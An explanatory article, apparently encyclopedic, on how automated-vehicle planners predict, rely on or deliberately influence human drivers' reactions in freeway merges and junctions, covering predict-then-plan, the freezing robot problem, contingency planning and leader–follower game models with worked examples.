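# Automated vehicles that plan by influencing human drivers

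## Planning a drive among people who react

In an automated vehicle, software does the driving. Other drivers react to what they see the vehicle do. They brake for it, close up to keep it out, or hang back to let it in. Engineers have long written driving software that predicts what these drivers will do and stays out of their way. Since about 2016, some researchers have designed software that takes drivers' reactions into account and moves the vehicle to cause them. People disagree about whether a vehicle should do this, and within what limits.

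An automated vehicle is on a freeway on-ramp with two hundred metres of ramp left. The lane beside it is full and slow, and none of the gaps between the cars is long enough to enter. A driver level with the vehicle's rear wheels has seen its indicator. If she eases off for a few seconds, a gap opens in front of her and the merge is simple; otherwise, the vehicle will have to slow down and try again further along. Its sensors cannot measure this gap, which will exist only if she makes it. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019) states that where the gaps are too short, the merging vehicle gets in only if drivers on the main lane agree to yield. Whether they agree depends partly on positions and speeds, which the vehicle can measure. *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (2021) points out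 that it also depends on driving style, personality and mood, which the vehicle can only guess.

The problem arises on freeways and, at lower speed, when a car changes lanes in a city queue. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, paused its freeway rides across the United States in November 2026 after repeated incidents in construction zones, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

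### What the planner computes

The planner is the part of the software that chooses the vehicle's motion for the next few seconds. Using the latest measurements, it compares possible trajectories over a short period ahead, called the horizon, and picks the best one. The vehicle carries out only the first step of that trajectory. It then takes new measurements, and the planner repeats the process with the horizon moved forward by one step. Engineers call this receding-horizon planning, or model predictive control.

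Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, say that a trajectory planner in a drone runs about ten times a second, and that robots can now run this kind of optimisation tens or hundreds of times a second. He, Dong and Li (2025), in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, plan five seconds ahead for a vehicle at a simulated junction. A vehicle that planned five seconds ahead and replanned ten times a second would carry out only the first tenth of a second of each plan and discard the rest. The discarded part still matters because the planner chooses the first step to lead into it. For example, a vehicle drifts towards the lane line now because its plan is to move into a gap four seconds later.

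Replanning also lets the vehicle abandon a manoeuvre. If the driver behind speeds up, the next plan takes that into account and the vehicle can drop back. But *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that repeated optimisation does not guarantee robustness; it also depends on sensing, the quality of the predictions, computing time, and how much control the vehicle still has. On a ramp, that control can run out. If the vehicle is halfway across the line with ten metres of ramp left and no good plan remains, replanning every tenth of a second is little use.

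To rank trajectories the planner needs a score. The formula that supplies it is the reward function, higher being better (many papers use a cost function, which is the same thing with the sign reversed). The one that He and colleagues use is short enough to give whole:

$$R_t = (s_t - s_0) - w_1(1+v_t)\,c_t - w_2\,|a_t|$$

Here $s_t - s_0$ is the distance covered so far, $v_t$ the speed and $a_t$ the acceleration. The term $c_t$ is 1 if the two vehicles come within one and a half car lengths of each other and 0 otherwise. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set how many metres of progress the planner will give up to avoid a collision or hard acceleration and braking. The planner adds up the score over the horizon for each of eleven candidate speed profiles and takes the profile with the highest expected total. The factor $(1+v_t)$ makes the collision penalty grow with speed. If the penalty were flat,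 slowing down before an unavoidable collision would not reduce it, so the planner would score best by driving into the collision at full speed.

Engineers can write the vehicle's reward function themselves, but they have to estimate the human driver's from recorded driving, using a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The method assumes that the recorded driver was doing roughly what scored best for her (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*). It searches for a reward function under which her driving would score roughly best. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh (2020) takes the unknown function to be a weighted sum of features, such as distance to the lane edge and to other cars, and finds the weights from people's driving in a simulator.

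More than one reward function always fits the data. Gammelli and colleagues give the extreme example of a reward that is zero for everything, which makes any driving optimal. Each version of the method therefore needs a further principle for choosing among the functions that fit, and a common one is to assume as little as possible beyond the data. A planner that uses an estimated reward function also depends on the principle used to choose it.

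Given a reward function for the human, the software can compute what she would do if the vehicle moved in a certain way. Her best response is the action that scores highest for her, given what the vehicle does:

$$u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x, u_R, u_H)$$

where $x$ stands for the present positions and speeds, $u_R$ for the vehicle's action and $u_H$ for hers. Her action appears on the left as a function of the vehicle's, and a good deal of the dispute is about whether to plan with that dependence or leave it out. Under the older procedure, predict-then-plan, the software settles a forecast of $u_H$ first and holds it fixed while choosing $u_R$. He and colleagues grant that this is light on computation, and object that it misses the action and reaction between the two drivers. An influence-aware planner computes how $u_H$ will change with each $u_R$ it considers, and chooses accordingly.

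### The merge game

The scene on the ramp can be simplified to a game in which each side has two choices. The vehicle goes (moves into the lane now) or waits (stays on the ramp for a later gap). The human driver yields (slows down) or holds (keeps her speed). In each cell below, the first number is the vehicle's payoff and the second is the driver's.

| | Human yields | Human holds |
|---|---|---|
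| **Vehicle goes** | 3, 1 | −20, −20 |
| **Vehicle waits** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Each side does best by passing first, and second best by letting the other pass. If both defer, she has slowed for nothing and the vehicle is still on the ramp. If neither defers, they collide. The numbers are illustrative, but games of this form are common in the literature. In *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the vehicle merges or yields while the driver on the main lane yields or accelerates. *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model* (2020) has that driver yield or block, and treats the merge as a game played repeatedly from the moment the merging car reaches the acceleration lane. A repeated game is closer than a one-shot game to how a planner works, because a planner chooses again each cycle.

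If the vehicle goes, her best response is to yield, which gets her 1 instead of −20. If it waits, her best response is to hold, which gets her 3 instead of 0. The vehicle's best response is to go if she yields and wait if she holds. Two pairs of choices, go/yield and wait/hold, are therefore stable, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its own choice alone. Game theorists call such a pair a Nash equilibrium. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) surveys the concept's uses in driving. The payoffs add up to 4 in both pairs, so moving from wait/hold to go/yield only transfers two points from the human to the vehicle.

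Now suppose the vehicle does not know what she will do, and puts the chance that she yields at $p$. Going is worth

$$3p - 20(1-p) = 23p - 20$$

to the vehicle on average, and waiting is worth

$$0 \cdot p + 1 \cdot (1-p) = 1 - p.$$

Going is better when $23p - 20 > 1 - p$, that is, when $24p > 21$, or $p > 0.875$. The vehicle should therefore go only if it estimates more than a seven-in-eight chance that she will make room. Even at $p = 0.8$, waiting is better, since it is worth 0.2 and going is worth −1.6.

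For a crash payoff of $-C$, the threshold is $(C+1)/(C+4)$, which rises from 0.875 at $C = 20$ to 0.9985 at $C = 2{,}000$. A penalty of 20 is unrealistically low, because a vehicle that went whenever $p$ reached 0.9 could crash in one attempt out of ten. With a realistic penalty, $p$ must be close to 1 before the vehicle goes. If $p$ never gets that high, the vehicle may wait on the ramp indefinitely, a failure known as the freezing robot problem.

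The decision therefore depends almost entirely on $p$, and the calculation above implicitly assumes that $p$ is the same whether the vehicle goes or waits. But her best response depends on which the vehicle does, so $p$ does too. Suppose the same drivers make room 20% of the time for a vehicle that stays put on the ramp and 95% of the time for one whose nose is already over the line. A planner that puts the first figure into the formula finds going worth −15.4 and waits. A planner that uses the second figure for going finds it worth 1.85, which is more than waiting can ever be worth, and goes.

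Strictly, a planner that separates the two cases has to redo the comparison. If she always holds when the vehicle waits, waiting is worth 1 for certain, and going is better only if the chance that she yields when the vehicle goes exceeds 21/23, or about 0.913. This threshold is a little higher than 0.875, but the vehicle can affect her chance of yielding by the way it moves.

If she always played her best response, that chance would be 1 and the vehicle could go every time. To do that, she has to notice the vehicle in time to brake, believe that it is really coming, and care about the outcomes in roughly the proportions the table assumes. How often real drivers fall short of that has to be measured, and some planners try to learn it driver by driver. The planner in *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) starts with the same estimate of willingness to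 yield for every driver, revises it as each one responds to the vehicle, and combines it with the size of the gap and the distance to the gap.

The table also doesn't show who moves first, and the order matters. If the vehicle could commit before she chose, it would pick go, predict that she would yield, and collect 3. If she could commit first, she would hold and collect 3. A game in which one side commits and the other responds is called a leader–follower, or Stackelberg, game. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), this model suits encounters with a clear order of commitment, while the Nash equilibrium suits those closer to simultaneous negotiation.

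In real merges, the two vehicles sometimes change speed almost together and sometimes one after the other. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, used six collections of recorded traffic to time when each of two interacting vehicles first departed from the speed expected for its route and the road. In merges, the two vehicles' changes of speed fell within 0.4 seconds of each other in 44 to 59 per cent of cases, depending on the collection, and came in a clear order in 34 to 48 per cent. Where there was an order, it usually lasted, and the vehicles repeatedly swapped order in no more than a fifth of those cases. These timings cannot show who was leading whom, because a driver may have decided well before her speed visibly changed. But they do make it hard to defend any one order of play as the right model for every merge.

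### Six answers

May a planner count on a human driver's reaction, cause it, or exploit it? A vehicle counts on her yielding if it enters a gap she hasn't finished opening. It causes her to yield if it moves over so that she will brake. It exploits her if it goes because she would rather lose two points by yielding than twenty-three by not yielding, compared with being left to pass first. A single movement of the steering wheel can do all three, which is partly why people who look at the same merge disagree about it.

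There are six main answers, some of which a designer could combine:

- The vehicle should forecast what others will do and keep clear of them, without relying on anyone to make room, an approach that Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, describe as the traditional one.
- It may lead, choosing a motion for the response it will draw, as in the first influence-aware planner, which Sadigh and colleagues built; by extension it may also probe, like the vehicle in the 2018 sequel, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, that inches forward at a junction to find out whether it can go through.
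- It should negotiate as an equal, looking for a pair of actions that suits both sides and casting neither as the follower, which is the idea behind planners such as the one in *Driving is a Game* (2025).
- It may influence other drivers so long as it pays for what it imposes, through a term in its reward function that counts their losses against it.
- It should obey fixed rules about when it may rely on others to yield, and no amount of progress should buy an exception.
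- It should use its influence for the benefit of the whole traffic, as when, in an example of Sadigh's, a few automated vehicles take the longer of two highways and so relieve the crowded one.

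## The case for predicting other drivers and keeping clear

A vehicle that keeps clear enters only gaps that it expects to exist regardless of what it does. On the ramp, it predicts where each car in the slow lane will be over the next few seconds and merges if one of the gaps will be big enough. If the driver beside its rear wheels slows down, the vehicle can use the room she leaves, but it does nothing to make her slow down, and its plan is still safe if she doesn't.

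The best argument for driving this way is that the vehicle loses less when its model of the human is wrong. In the merge game, a vehicle that waits for a driver who would have yielded gets 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3 points. A vehicle that goes when the driver holds gets −20 instead of the 1 it would have got by waiting, a loss of 21. (The seven-in-eight threshold is the larger loss divided by the sum of the two, 21/24.) Every model of human drivers is wrong somewhere, so a designer has good reason to prefer errors that lose 3 points to errors that lose 21.

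*Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (Li, Isele and colleagues, 2023) reports the same asymmetry in simulation. The vehicle had 25 seconds to turn left from a stop sign across traffic that did not have to stop, and its software labelled each driver as aggressive or conservative. When the researchers relabelled conservative drivers as aggressive half the time, the vehicle collided less often but ran out of time more often. The opposite error, which overestimated drivers' readiness to yield, increased collisions and reduced timeouts only slightly.

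Keeping clear also makes it easier to say who is responsible for a crash. An investigator can check whether the vehicle moved into free space, without having to decide whether another driver ought to have braked for it or whether the software was right to count on that.

Designers can choose how pessimistically a vehicle plans. In *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game* (2020), the vehicle plans as though an oncoming car will act uncooperatively for an initial period. Lengthening this period makes the planned manoeuvres more drastic, but because the vehicle replans, it does not have to carry them out in full.

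### Forecast first, then plan

In each planning cycle, predict-then-plan software forecasts every nearby car's path separately, often by supposing that the car will keep its speed apart from random changes, and attaches a margin of error. Only then does it score candidate paths for the vehicle against these forecasts. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, writes the expected cost of a path $f_R$ as

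$$J(f_R \mid z) = \int c(f_R, f)\,p(f \mid z)\,df$$

where $z$ stands for the measurements so far, $f$ for the paths of everyone else, and $c$ for a cost made up of the path's length and penalties for collisions. The forecast is $p(f \mid z)$, and $f_R$ does not appear in it. Whichever path the planner tries out, the other people in the forecast do exactly the same thing.

The margin of error grows with every step into the future. In a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, the uncertainty $\Sigma$ about a car's position and speed follows

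$$\Sigma_{k+1} = A\,\Sigma_k A^\top + F\,W F^\top.$$

The matrix $A$ carries the present uncertainty forward, so a small error in speed becomes a larger error in position. The second term adds uncertainty about how the driver will use the pedals during the step. A new measurement would shrink $\Sigma$, but none is available for future steps.

An example with invented numbers shows how fast this closes a gap. Two cars in the slow lane are 15 metres apart, and the automated vehicle is 5 metres long, leaving 10 metres to spare. The planner knows both cars' positions and speeds exactly at the start. Each driver's acceleration then varies randomly from second to second, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², and the planner keeps clear of each car by two standard deviations of its predicted position.

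| Seconds ahead | Standard deviation of each car's position | Room taken up by the two margins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 m | 2.0 m |
| 2 | 1.6 m | 6.3 m |
| 3 | 3.0 m | 11.8 m |
| 4 | 4.6 m | 18.3 m |

By the third second of the forecast, the margins fill all 10 metres and leave no gap, although neither driver has done anything to close it. A merge takes several seconds, so the planner rejects it.

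Because the vehicle replans as it drives, it will have newer measurements by the time it reaches the gap. Some designers therefore hold the margin at the size of the measurement error instead of letting it grow. The vehicle can then plan to enter the 15-metre gap, but not one that is too short to begin with.

### The freezing robot problem

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, studied this failure in robots that move through crowds. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rates every path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. Imprecise predictions seem to cause the problem, so many researchers built better models of how individual people walk.

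Trautman's thesis proves that this cannot be enough. Suppose the planner knows the exact path that each of $n$ people will take. The integral above then reduces to $c(f_R, \bar z_1, \dots, \bar z_n)$, the cost of crossing a floor where $n$ paths are already fixed. Each extra person takes up some of the same floor, so the cost of even the best route rises as the crowd grows. Uncertainty about the paths leaves the robot even less room. For example, a group walking shoulder to shoulder towards the robot is easy to predict and leaves no way through, yet the group would part if the robot kept coming. In one cafeteria run, a robot that did not account for people making way hit a wall while trying to avoid them.

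In this proof, a "perfect" forecast correctly predicts where people would go if the robot had no effect on them. It therefore leaves out their stepping aside for the robot, as they would in reality, and this omission causes the freezing. The proof does not give the density at which freezing begins, and a predict-then-plan vehicle may never have the problem in light traffic.

Trautman's remedy is to forecast everyone together, robot included. He multiplies the separate forecasts by a factor for each pair at each moment,

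$$1 - \alpha\,e^{-d^2/2h^2},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two and $h$ sets how much room they keep. The factor is close to 1 when they are far apart and falls to $1-\alpha$ when they would collide. With $\alpha = 0.99$, a joint future with one such collision becomes a hundred times less likely. The planner finds the most probable set of paths for everyone and drives the robot's part of it, so the group parts a little and the robot shifts a little. Trautman rejects the simpler assumption that people will always give way, which he says would produce an "obnoxious robot", and a dangerous one. If someone does not make room, the measurements come to outweigh the expectation that she will, and the robot goes round her.

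*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, over 488 runs. The robot had to cross six metres of floor between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. A run counted as unsafe if an operator had to stop the robot because it came within a metre of someone and neither was managing to avoid the other. The predict-then-plan robot was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs. The cooperative planner was unsafe in 19% of 108 runs, and a version of it without the model of where diners were heading was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs. The last figure bears most directly on the proof, because this version had poorer forecasts of individuals than the predict-then-plan robot but was unsafe less than half as often.

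The robot that tried to keep clear was the less safe one because, when it found no way through the crowd, it crept along the walls, where its steering was too imprecise to avoid collisions. The team also ran a simpler defensive robot that drove straight at its goal and changed only its speed, ruling out any speed that looked unsafe over the next half second. It was safe in every run, but in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre it stopped and waited for them to thin out. Of the two defensive robots, the claim that errors cause delays rather than crashes therefore held only for the one that could not steer around people.

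These robots moved slowly among people on foot, who can easily step aside. The people also had to notice the robot. Diners hardly saw an early version when there were more than 0.3 people per square metre, so the team gave it a bulkier body and a sun hat. Above 0.8 people per square metre, the cooperative planners also failed consistently.

### Merges and left turns

A slow queue of cars poses the same problem as the shoulder-to-shoulder group, although drivers can make room only by changing speed or lane. The simulations in *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* used cars 4.8 metres long, with average gaps as short as 2.4 metres. Even a perfect forecast of such a queue shows no space for another car, and a vehicle that waits for a gap may wait as long as the queue lasts. Gaps can also be too short in time for an unprotected left turn, which crosses oncoming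 traffic without a green arrow. If the turn takes six seconds and the oncoming cars are four seconds apart, the vehicle can turn only when an oncoming driver slows down.

The 2019 planner gets round this by asking what its own presence changes. It picks one driver to negotiate with and forecasts what she would do if the vehicle were not there, using her speed and the shape of the road. It then credits every departure from that forecast to the vehicle's own move. In simplified notation, the probability of her next action $a_t$ is

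$$P(a_t \mid a_{t-1}, s_H, s_R) \propto \frac{P(a_t \mid a_{t-1}, s_H)\,P(a_t \mid s_R)}{P(a_t)}$$

where $s_H$ is her car's state and $s_R$ the vehicle's. The first factor covers her carrying on as she was, and the second covers her response to the vehicle. Predict-then-plan keeps only the first.

The planner treats everything the other driver does as a response to the automated vehicle. The paper acknowledges that this is a simplification, since a real driver may brake because of someone three cars ahead. The planner would then mistake her braking for a sign that she was letting it in, and she would speed up again when the queue moved. As a safeguard, it attempts a merge only if it can still slow down and return to its lane if she does not yield. In simulation, merges took an average of 14.4 seconds with 2.4-metre gaps, 10.9 seconds with 4.8-metre gaps and 4.5 seconds with 9.6-metre gaps.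 The simulated drivers followed hand-written rules, under which some yielded and others sped up to block the merge. The experiment did not include a predict-then-plan vehicle, so it does not show how much time the method saves.

Li, Isele and colleagues learn the same comparison from data. One network predicts traffic without the automated vehicle, and another predicts it with the vehicle present. The squared distance between a driver's two predicted paths measures how much the vehicle can influence that driver. A driver who is about to stop for a pedestrian anyway scores near zero, so the vehicle has no reason to negotiate with her.

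### Ways to stay cautious and still move

Defenders of keeping clear can answer that much of the freezing comes from making the vehicle choose a single path too early. Contingency planning removes that demand. The planner prepares a separate plan for each thing the other driver might do, and requires all the plans to begin with the same movement. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, set this out as a problem over branches $b$, which in outline is

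$$\min \sum_b w_b \sum_k c(x_k^b, u_k^b) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_k^b = u_k^{b'} \ \text{ for } k < \tau(b,b').$$

Here $x_k^b$ and $u_k^b$ are the vehicle's state and action at step $k$ of branch $b$, $w_b$ is the branch's weight, and $\tau(b,b')$ is the first moment at which the vehicle can tell the two branches apart. Until then, its actions must be identical in both. Each branch must satisfy the safety constraints on its own, and designers can also require it to end in a state from which a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking, keeps the vehicle safe.

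In the merge game, suppose the vehicle can hold a position from which it can still go or wait, and that the driver shows her choice before it has to commit. It then gets 3 if she yields and 1 if she holds, or

$$3p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 2p$$

on average. With the 20% of drivers who make room for a vehicle that stays on the ramp, that comes to 1.4. Moving over regardless was worth 1.85, but only with a crash payoff of −20. At −2,000 it is worth about −97, and the contingency plan still gets 1.4 because it never stakes anything on her yielding.

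The simulations in *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) support this approach at crossings and with an oncoming car that may turn left across the vehicle's path. Three seconds in, the planner could not determine whether the other car would brake, and it had a response ready for either case. The vehicle got through more often, with no increase in collisions.

The timing of the branching matters a lot. Separating the branches early assumes that the other driver's behaviour will be clear by then. If they stay together for the whole horizon, one path has to suit every forecast, and the vehicle freezes again. Some planners set the branching time in advance, as *CoPlanner* (2025) does with a shared short-term segment followed by separate long-term branches. Others calculate it while driving. In both cases, the safety constraints cover only the behaviour included in the tree.

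Contingency planning also does not change the 20%. Zheng and colleagues call a planner passive if its forecasts ignore the effect of its own motion, and a passive planner cannot find out that 95% of drivers would yield if it moved over. If the vehicle could move its front end over the line and still get back safely, the same formula would give $1 + 2(0.95) = 2.9$. Being able to get back removes most of the danger, and influence provides the rest of the gain. Defenders of keeping clear have reason to be wary of that gain. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) reports on-ramp simulations in which planners whose forecasts did depend on their own motion collided in 15 to 25% of runs.

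A less drastic change is to measure risk differently. A planner that guards against the worst case never goes in the merge game, because the worst outcome of going is always −20. Several contingency planners instead use conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. Suppose that share is a tenth. If 99% of drivers yield to a vehicle that goes, the worst tenth of outcomes is one part crashes and nine parts successful merges, which averages 0.7. The worst tenth for waiting averages 0, so the vehicle goes. If 95% yield, the average for going drops to −8.5 and the vehicle waits. This measure keeps very unlikely crashes from ruling out a merge. But it only reweighs the forecast outcomes, so a vehicle that predicts a 20% chance of yielding will still stay on the ramp.

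The vehicle can also avoid places where it would freeze. *Frozone* (2020) does this for robots among pedestrians. It predicts which people are likely to block the robot, marks out the zone where the robot would get stuck, and steers round it. A road vehicle could similarly choose a junction with a protected turn, or make three right turns instead of a left. The detour takes longer, but nobody has to give way. Rerouting doesn't help a vehicle that is already on a ramp with two hundred metres left, or one on a trip where every route has a difficult merge.

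The remaining option is to accept the delay. For a single merge this is often sensible, since a half-minute wait is much better than a collision, though the drivers stuck behind an overly cautious robotaxi are delayed too. But the delay may grow. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) describes how people quickly learn that they can push in front of a robot that always stops, until it yields to everyone and makes no progress. Drivers have the same incentive, and once they know that the vehicle always waits, the 20% who used to make room have no reason to keep doing so.

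## The case for planning through human reactions

Even a vehicle that waits on a ramp affects the drivers beside it, who see it hanging back and close the gaps between them. Sadigh and colleagues think that because a vehicle's actions change what other drivers do, whether or not its software accounts for this, the planner should predict these changes and make use of them. If the planner ignores them, its forecasts will be wrong by an amount that depends on the vehicle's own motion.

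Proponents also complain that cars that only keep out of other drivers' way are hard to read as well as defensive. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), the dissertation that sets out the method in full, gives the example of an automated vehicle at a junction that is waiting for the driver on its right to go but cannot wave her through. Both lose time that the vehicle could save if it were able to influence her.

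### The other driver as a follower

Two drivers who meet on a road are playing a game in the game-theoretic sense, because each one's reward depends on what both do. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, which summarises the work of the group behind the 2016 paper, Dragan (2017) gives three reasons for not having a planner solve that game. The computation is intractable. When the two rewards differ, the game has many equilibria, and the planner has no way to determine which one the person has in mind. And people don't solve games to make everyday decisions, so even a correct solution would predict their behaviour poorly.

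The group had tried simpler models on other tasks. In one, the robot treats the person as a perfect collaborator who shares its reward, and works out the best joint plan. People soon depart from such a plan, but the model is still useful if the robot recomputes the plan. In an online experiment, 234 people solved route-planning puzzles with a robot partner, and the pairs finished significantly faster when the robot updated the plan after each of the person's moves than when it kept the original plan. In another model, a person who takes an object from a robot picks the grip that is comfortable at that moment, even if it will be awkward when she puts the object down. Here the robot was already planning through a human reaction, for the person's benefit, by holding the object so that the comfortable grip was also a good one for later.

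Drivers don't share the vehicle's goal, so the driving planner gives the human a reward function of her own. It assumes that she takes the vehicle's plan as fixed and plays her best response to it, $u_H^*$. The planner then picks the plan that scores highest for the vehicle with that response already inside it:

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x^0, u_R, u_H^*(x^0, u_R)\big)$$

Here $x^0$ is the present state of both cars, and $u_R$ and $u_H$ are sequences of steering and pedal movements over the horizon. This is a leader–follower game with the vehicle as leader. Sadigh calls the result an underactuated system, meaning a machine with fewer motors than moving parts. The vehicle can change the other car's motion only through the human driver's reaction, just as a crane operator can swing a load only by moving the trolley above it.

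The researchers learned $R_H$ by inverse reinforcement learning, from one person's driving in a simulator among automated cars that followed fixed routes. Besides the distances to the road's edges and to the other car, the features were distance from the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, and heading. The method treats a driver as noisily optimal, with

$$P(u_H \mid x^0, w) \propto \exp\big(R_H(x^0, u_R, u_H)\big),$$

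so that a trajectory scoring one point more is about 2.7 times as probable. It then finds the feature weights $w$ that make the recorded driving most likely. The noise serves only for learning, and once the weights are fixed the planner assumes that the driver will take the single best trajectory.

### The push example

A small example with one number for each driver shows what the nesting changes. The vehicle pushes into a gap by an amount $u$, and the driver behind the gap changes her speed by $h$, which is negative if she slows down. The units are arbitrary. The sum $u + h$ stands for how tight the situation is once both have moved. The rewards are

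$$R_H = -h^2 - (h+u)^2, \qquad R_R = -(u-2)^2 - (u+h)^2.$$

She dislikes changing speed and dislikes tightness. The vehicle's reward is best served by a push of 2 with no tightness left over.

Her reward is highest where its slope with respect to $h$, $-2h - 2(h+u)$, is zero. This gives $h = -u/2$, so she slows down enough to offset half of any push.

A predict-then-plan vehicle forecasts that she will keep her speed, so it sets $h = 0$, maximises $-(u-2)^2 - u^2$ and chooses $u = 1$. An influence-aware planner includes her response in the formula. Her response reduces the tightness to $u/2$, so the planner maximises $-(u-2)^2 - u^2/4$. Setting the slope to zero gives $-2(u-2) - u/2 = 0$, so $u = 1.6$.

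| Planner | Push $u$ | Her change of speed $h$ | Vehicle's reward | Her reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes $h = 0$ | 1 | −0.5 | −1.25 | −0.50 |
| Plans through her response | 1.6 | −0.8 | −0.80 | −1.28 |

The predict-then-plan vehicle also makes the human driver slow down. It predicts a reward of −2 but gets −1.25, because its forecast doesn't account for her making room. The influence-aware vehicle predicts her response correctly and gets a higher reward, but it leaves her worse off, which is why critics call such planners aggressive.

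### Computing how she will respond

In the push example a short formula gives her response. For two cars on a road there is no such formula, and the planner has to solve the human's optimisation again for every plan it tries. Lin and Tian name this nesting as the added difficulty of the approach. Sadigh's planner reduces the work by improving one candidate plan step by step, and for that it needs the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the plan raises the reward fastest:

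$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R}$$

The last term is the direct effect of the vehicle's motion on its own reward, and predict-then-plan uses only this term. The product before it is the indirect effect, through the human's response. The difficult factor in that product is $\partial u_H^*/\partial u_R$, how much her best response changes when the vehicle's plan changes.

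The planner obtains that quantity by implicit differentiation. At her best response her reward is level, so $\partial R_H/\partial u_H = 0$. When the vehicle's plan changes a little, she moves to a new best response, where her reward is level again. The equation therefore holds along the way, and differentiating it with respect to $u_R$ gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R} = 0,$$

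$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}.$$

In the push example, the two second derivatives are −4 and −2, and the formula correctly gives −1/2. At $u = 1$ and $h = -0.5$, the direct effect of pushing harder is +1 and the effect through her reaction is +0.5, so the planner pushes harder. At $u = 1.6$, the direct effect is −0.8 and the effect through her reaction is +0.8, so the two cancel and the search stops.

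With a standard optimisation routine, this runs close to real time. But the search is local, so it may refine a plan to pass behind the other car and never find a better plan to go ahead of it. The derivative also describes only small, smooth changes in the driver's response, so it cannot predict a jump like the one from holding to yielding in the merge game.

Other leader–follower planners avoid the derivative. The one in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives each car a list of candidate actions, finds the follower's best reply to each of the leader's actions, and picks the leader's action that gives the leader the best result after that reply. If several replies are equally good for the follower, it assumes the one that is best for the leader, which is optimistic when the follower is a person with no reason to help the leader. *MPCFormer* (2025)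 learns from data how surrounding cars react and adds those reactions to the planning problem as constraints. It treats the automated vehicle as the leader in the calculation, without implying that it has that role on the road.

### What the vehicles did

Sadigh tested the method in three scenarios. A control vehicle was rewarded for keeping up its speed and avoiding collisions. For the experimental vehicle, the researchers added a term that rewarded some effect on the human driver, and the planner had to find a way to produce it. Ten people, two women and eight men, all with at least two years' driving experience, drove with a steering wheel and pedals in a simulator that showed the road from above.

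| Effect that the added term rewarded | What the vehicle did | What participants did, compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Human drives slowly | Merged in front of her | Drove more slowly, $F(1,160) = 228.54$ |
| Human moves left, or right | Blocked two lanes | Moved further to the rewarded side, $F(2,227) = 55.58$ |
| Human crosses the junction first | Backed up slightly | Went first more often, $\chi^2(1,129) = 106.41$ |

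All three results had $p < 0.0001$. They come from many drives by the same ten people, so they show that the effects were reliable for this group but are much weaker evidence about drivers in general.

The vehicle reversed at the junction without being programmed to do so. Its planner found that moving back made it safer for the other driver to go, and so more likely that she would. Dragan points out that the movement works as a signal, although nothing in the planner represents communication. Defenders of the method consider this unprogrammed behaviour an important argument for it, because hand-written rules for nudging, blocking and waving would have to cover every junction separately.

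A vehicle can influence a driver even without an added term for influence in its objective. Sadigh and colleagues' vehicle planned conservatively and merged behind the human driver when they modelled her as a moving obstacle. Once they modelled how she would respond to the vehicle, it merged ahead of her, predicting that she would brake.

The user study varied what the vehicle was rewarded for, so it shows that a vehicle can produce the effects its designers intend. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* reports that a vehicle that plans through human reactions also reaches its own goals more efficiently than one that treats the person as a moving obstacle. Sadigh has since made the stronger claim that this kind of influence can lead people towards safer outcomes. A study of ten people in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt, is weak evidence for that claim.

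The participants also did not behave exactly as the model predicted. In the first scenario they slowed down as intended, but their speeds differed from those of a simulated driver who followed the model perfectly. Sadigh lists further limits: the simulator was simple, a real road would require a longer planning horizon, and the method handles one human driver at a time.

### What the driver must see, and must not do

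The method assumes that the human driver knows the vehicle's plan. In Sadigh's first formulation, the driver guesses the rest of the plan from what the vehicle has done so far and responds to that guess. The planner then replaces the guess with the real plan, on the assumption that the driver can extrapolate well enough over a short horizon. This is plausible when the vehicle is already drifting across the lane line, but less so when it is about to start.

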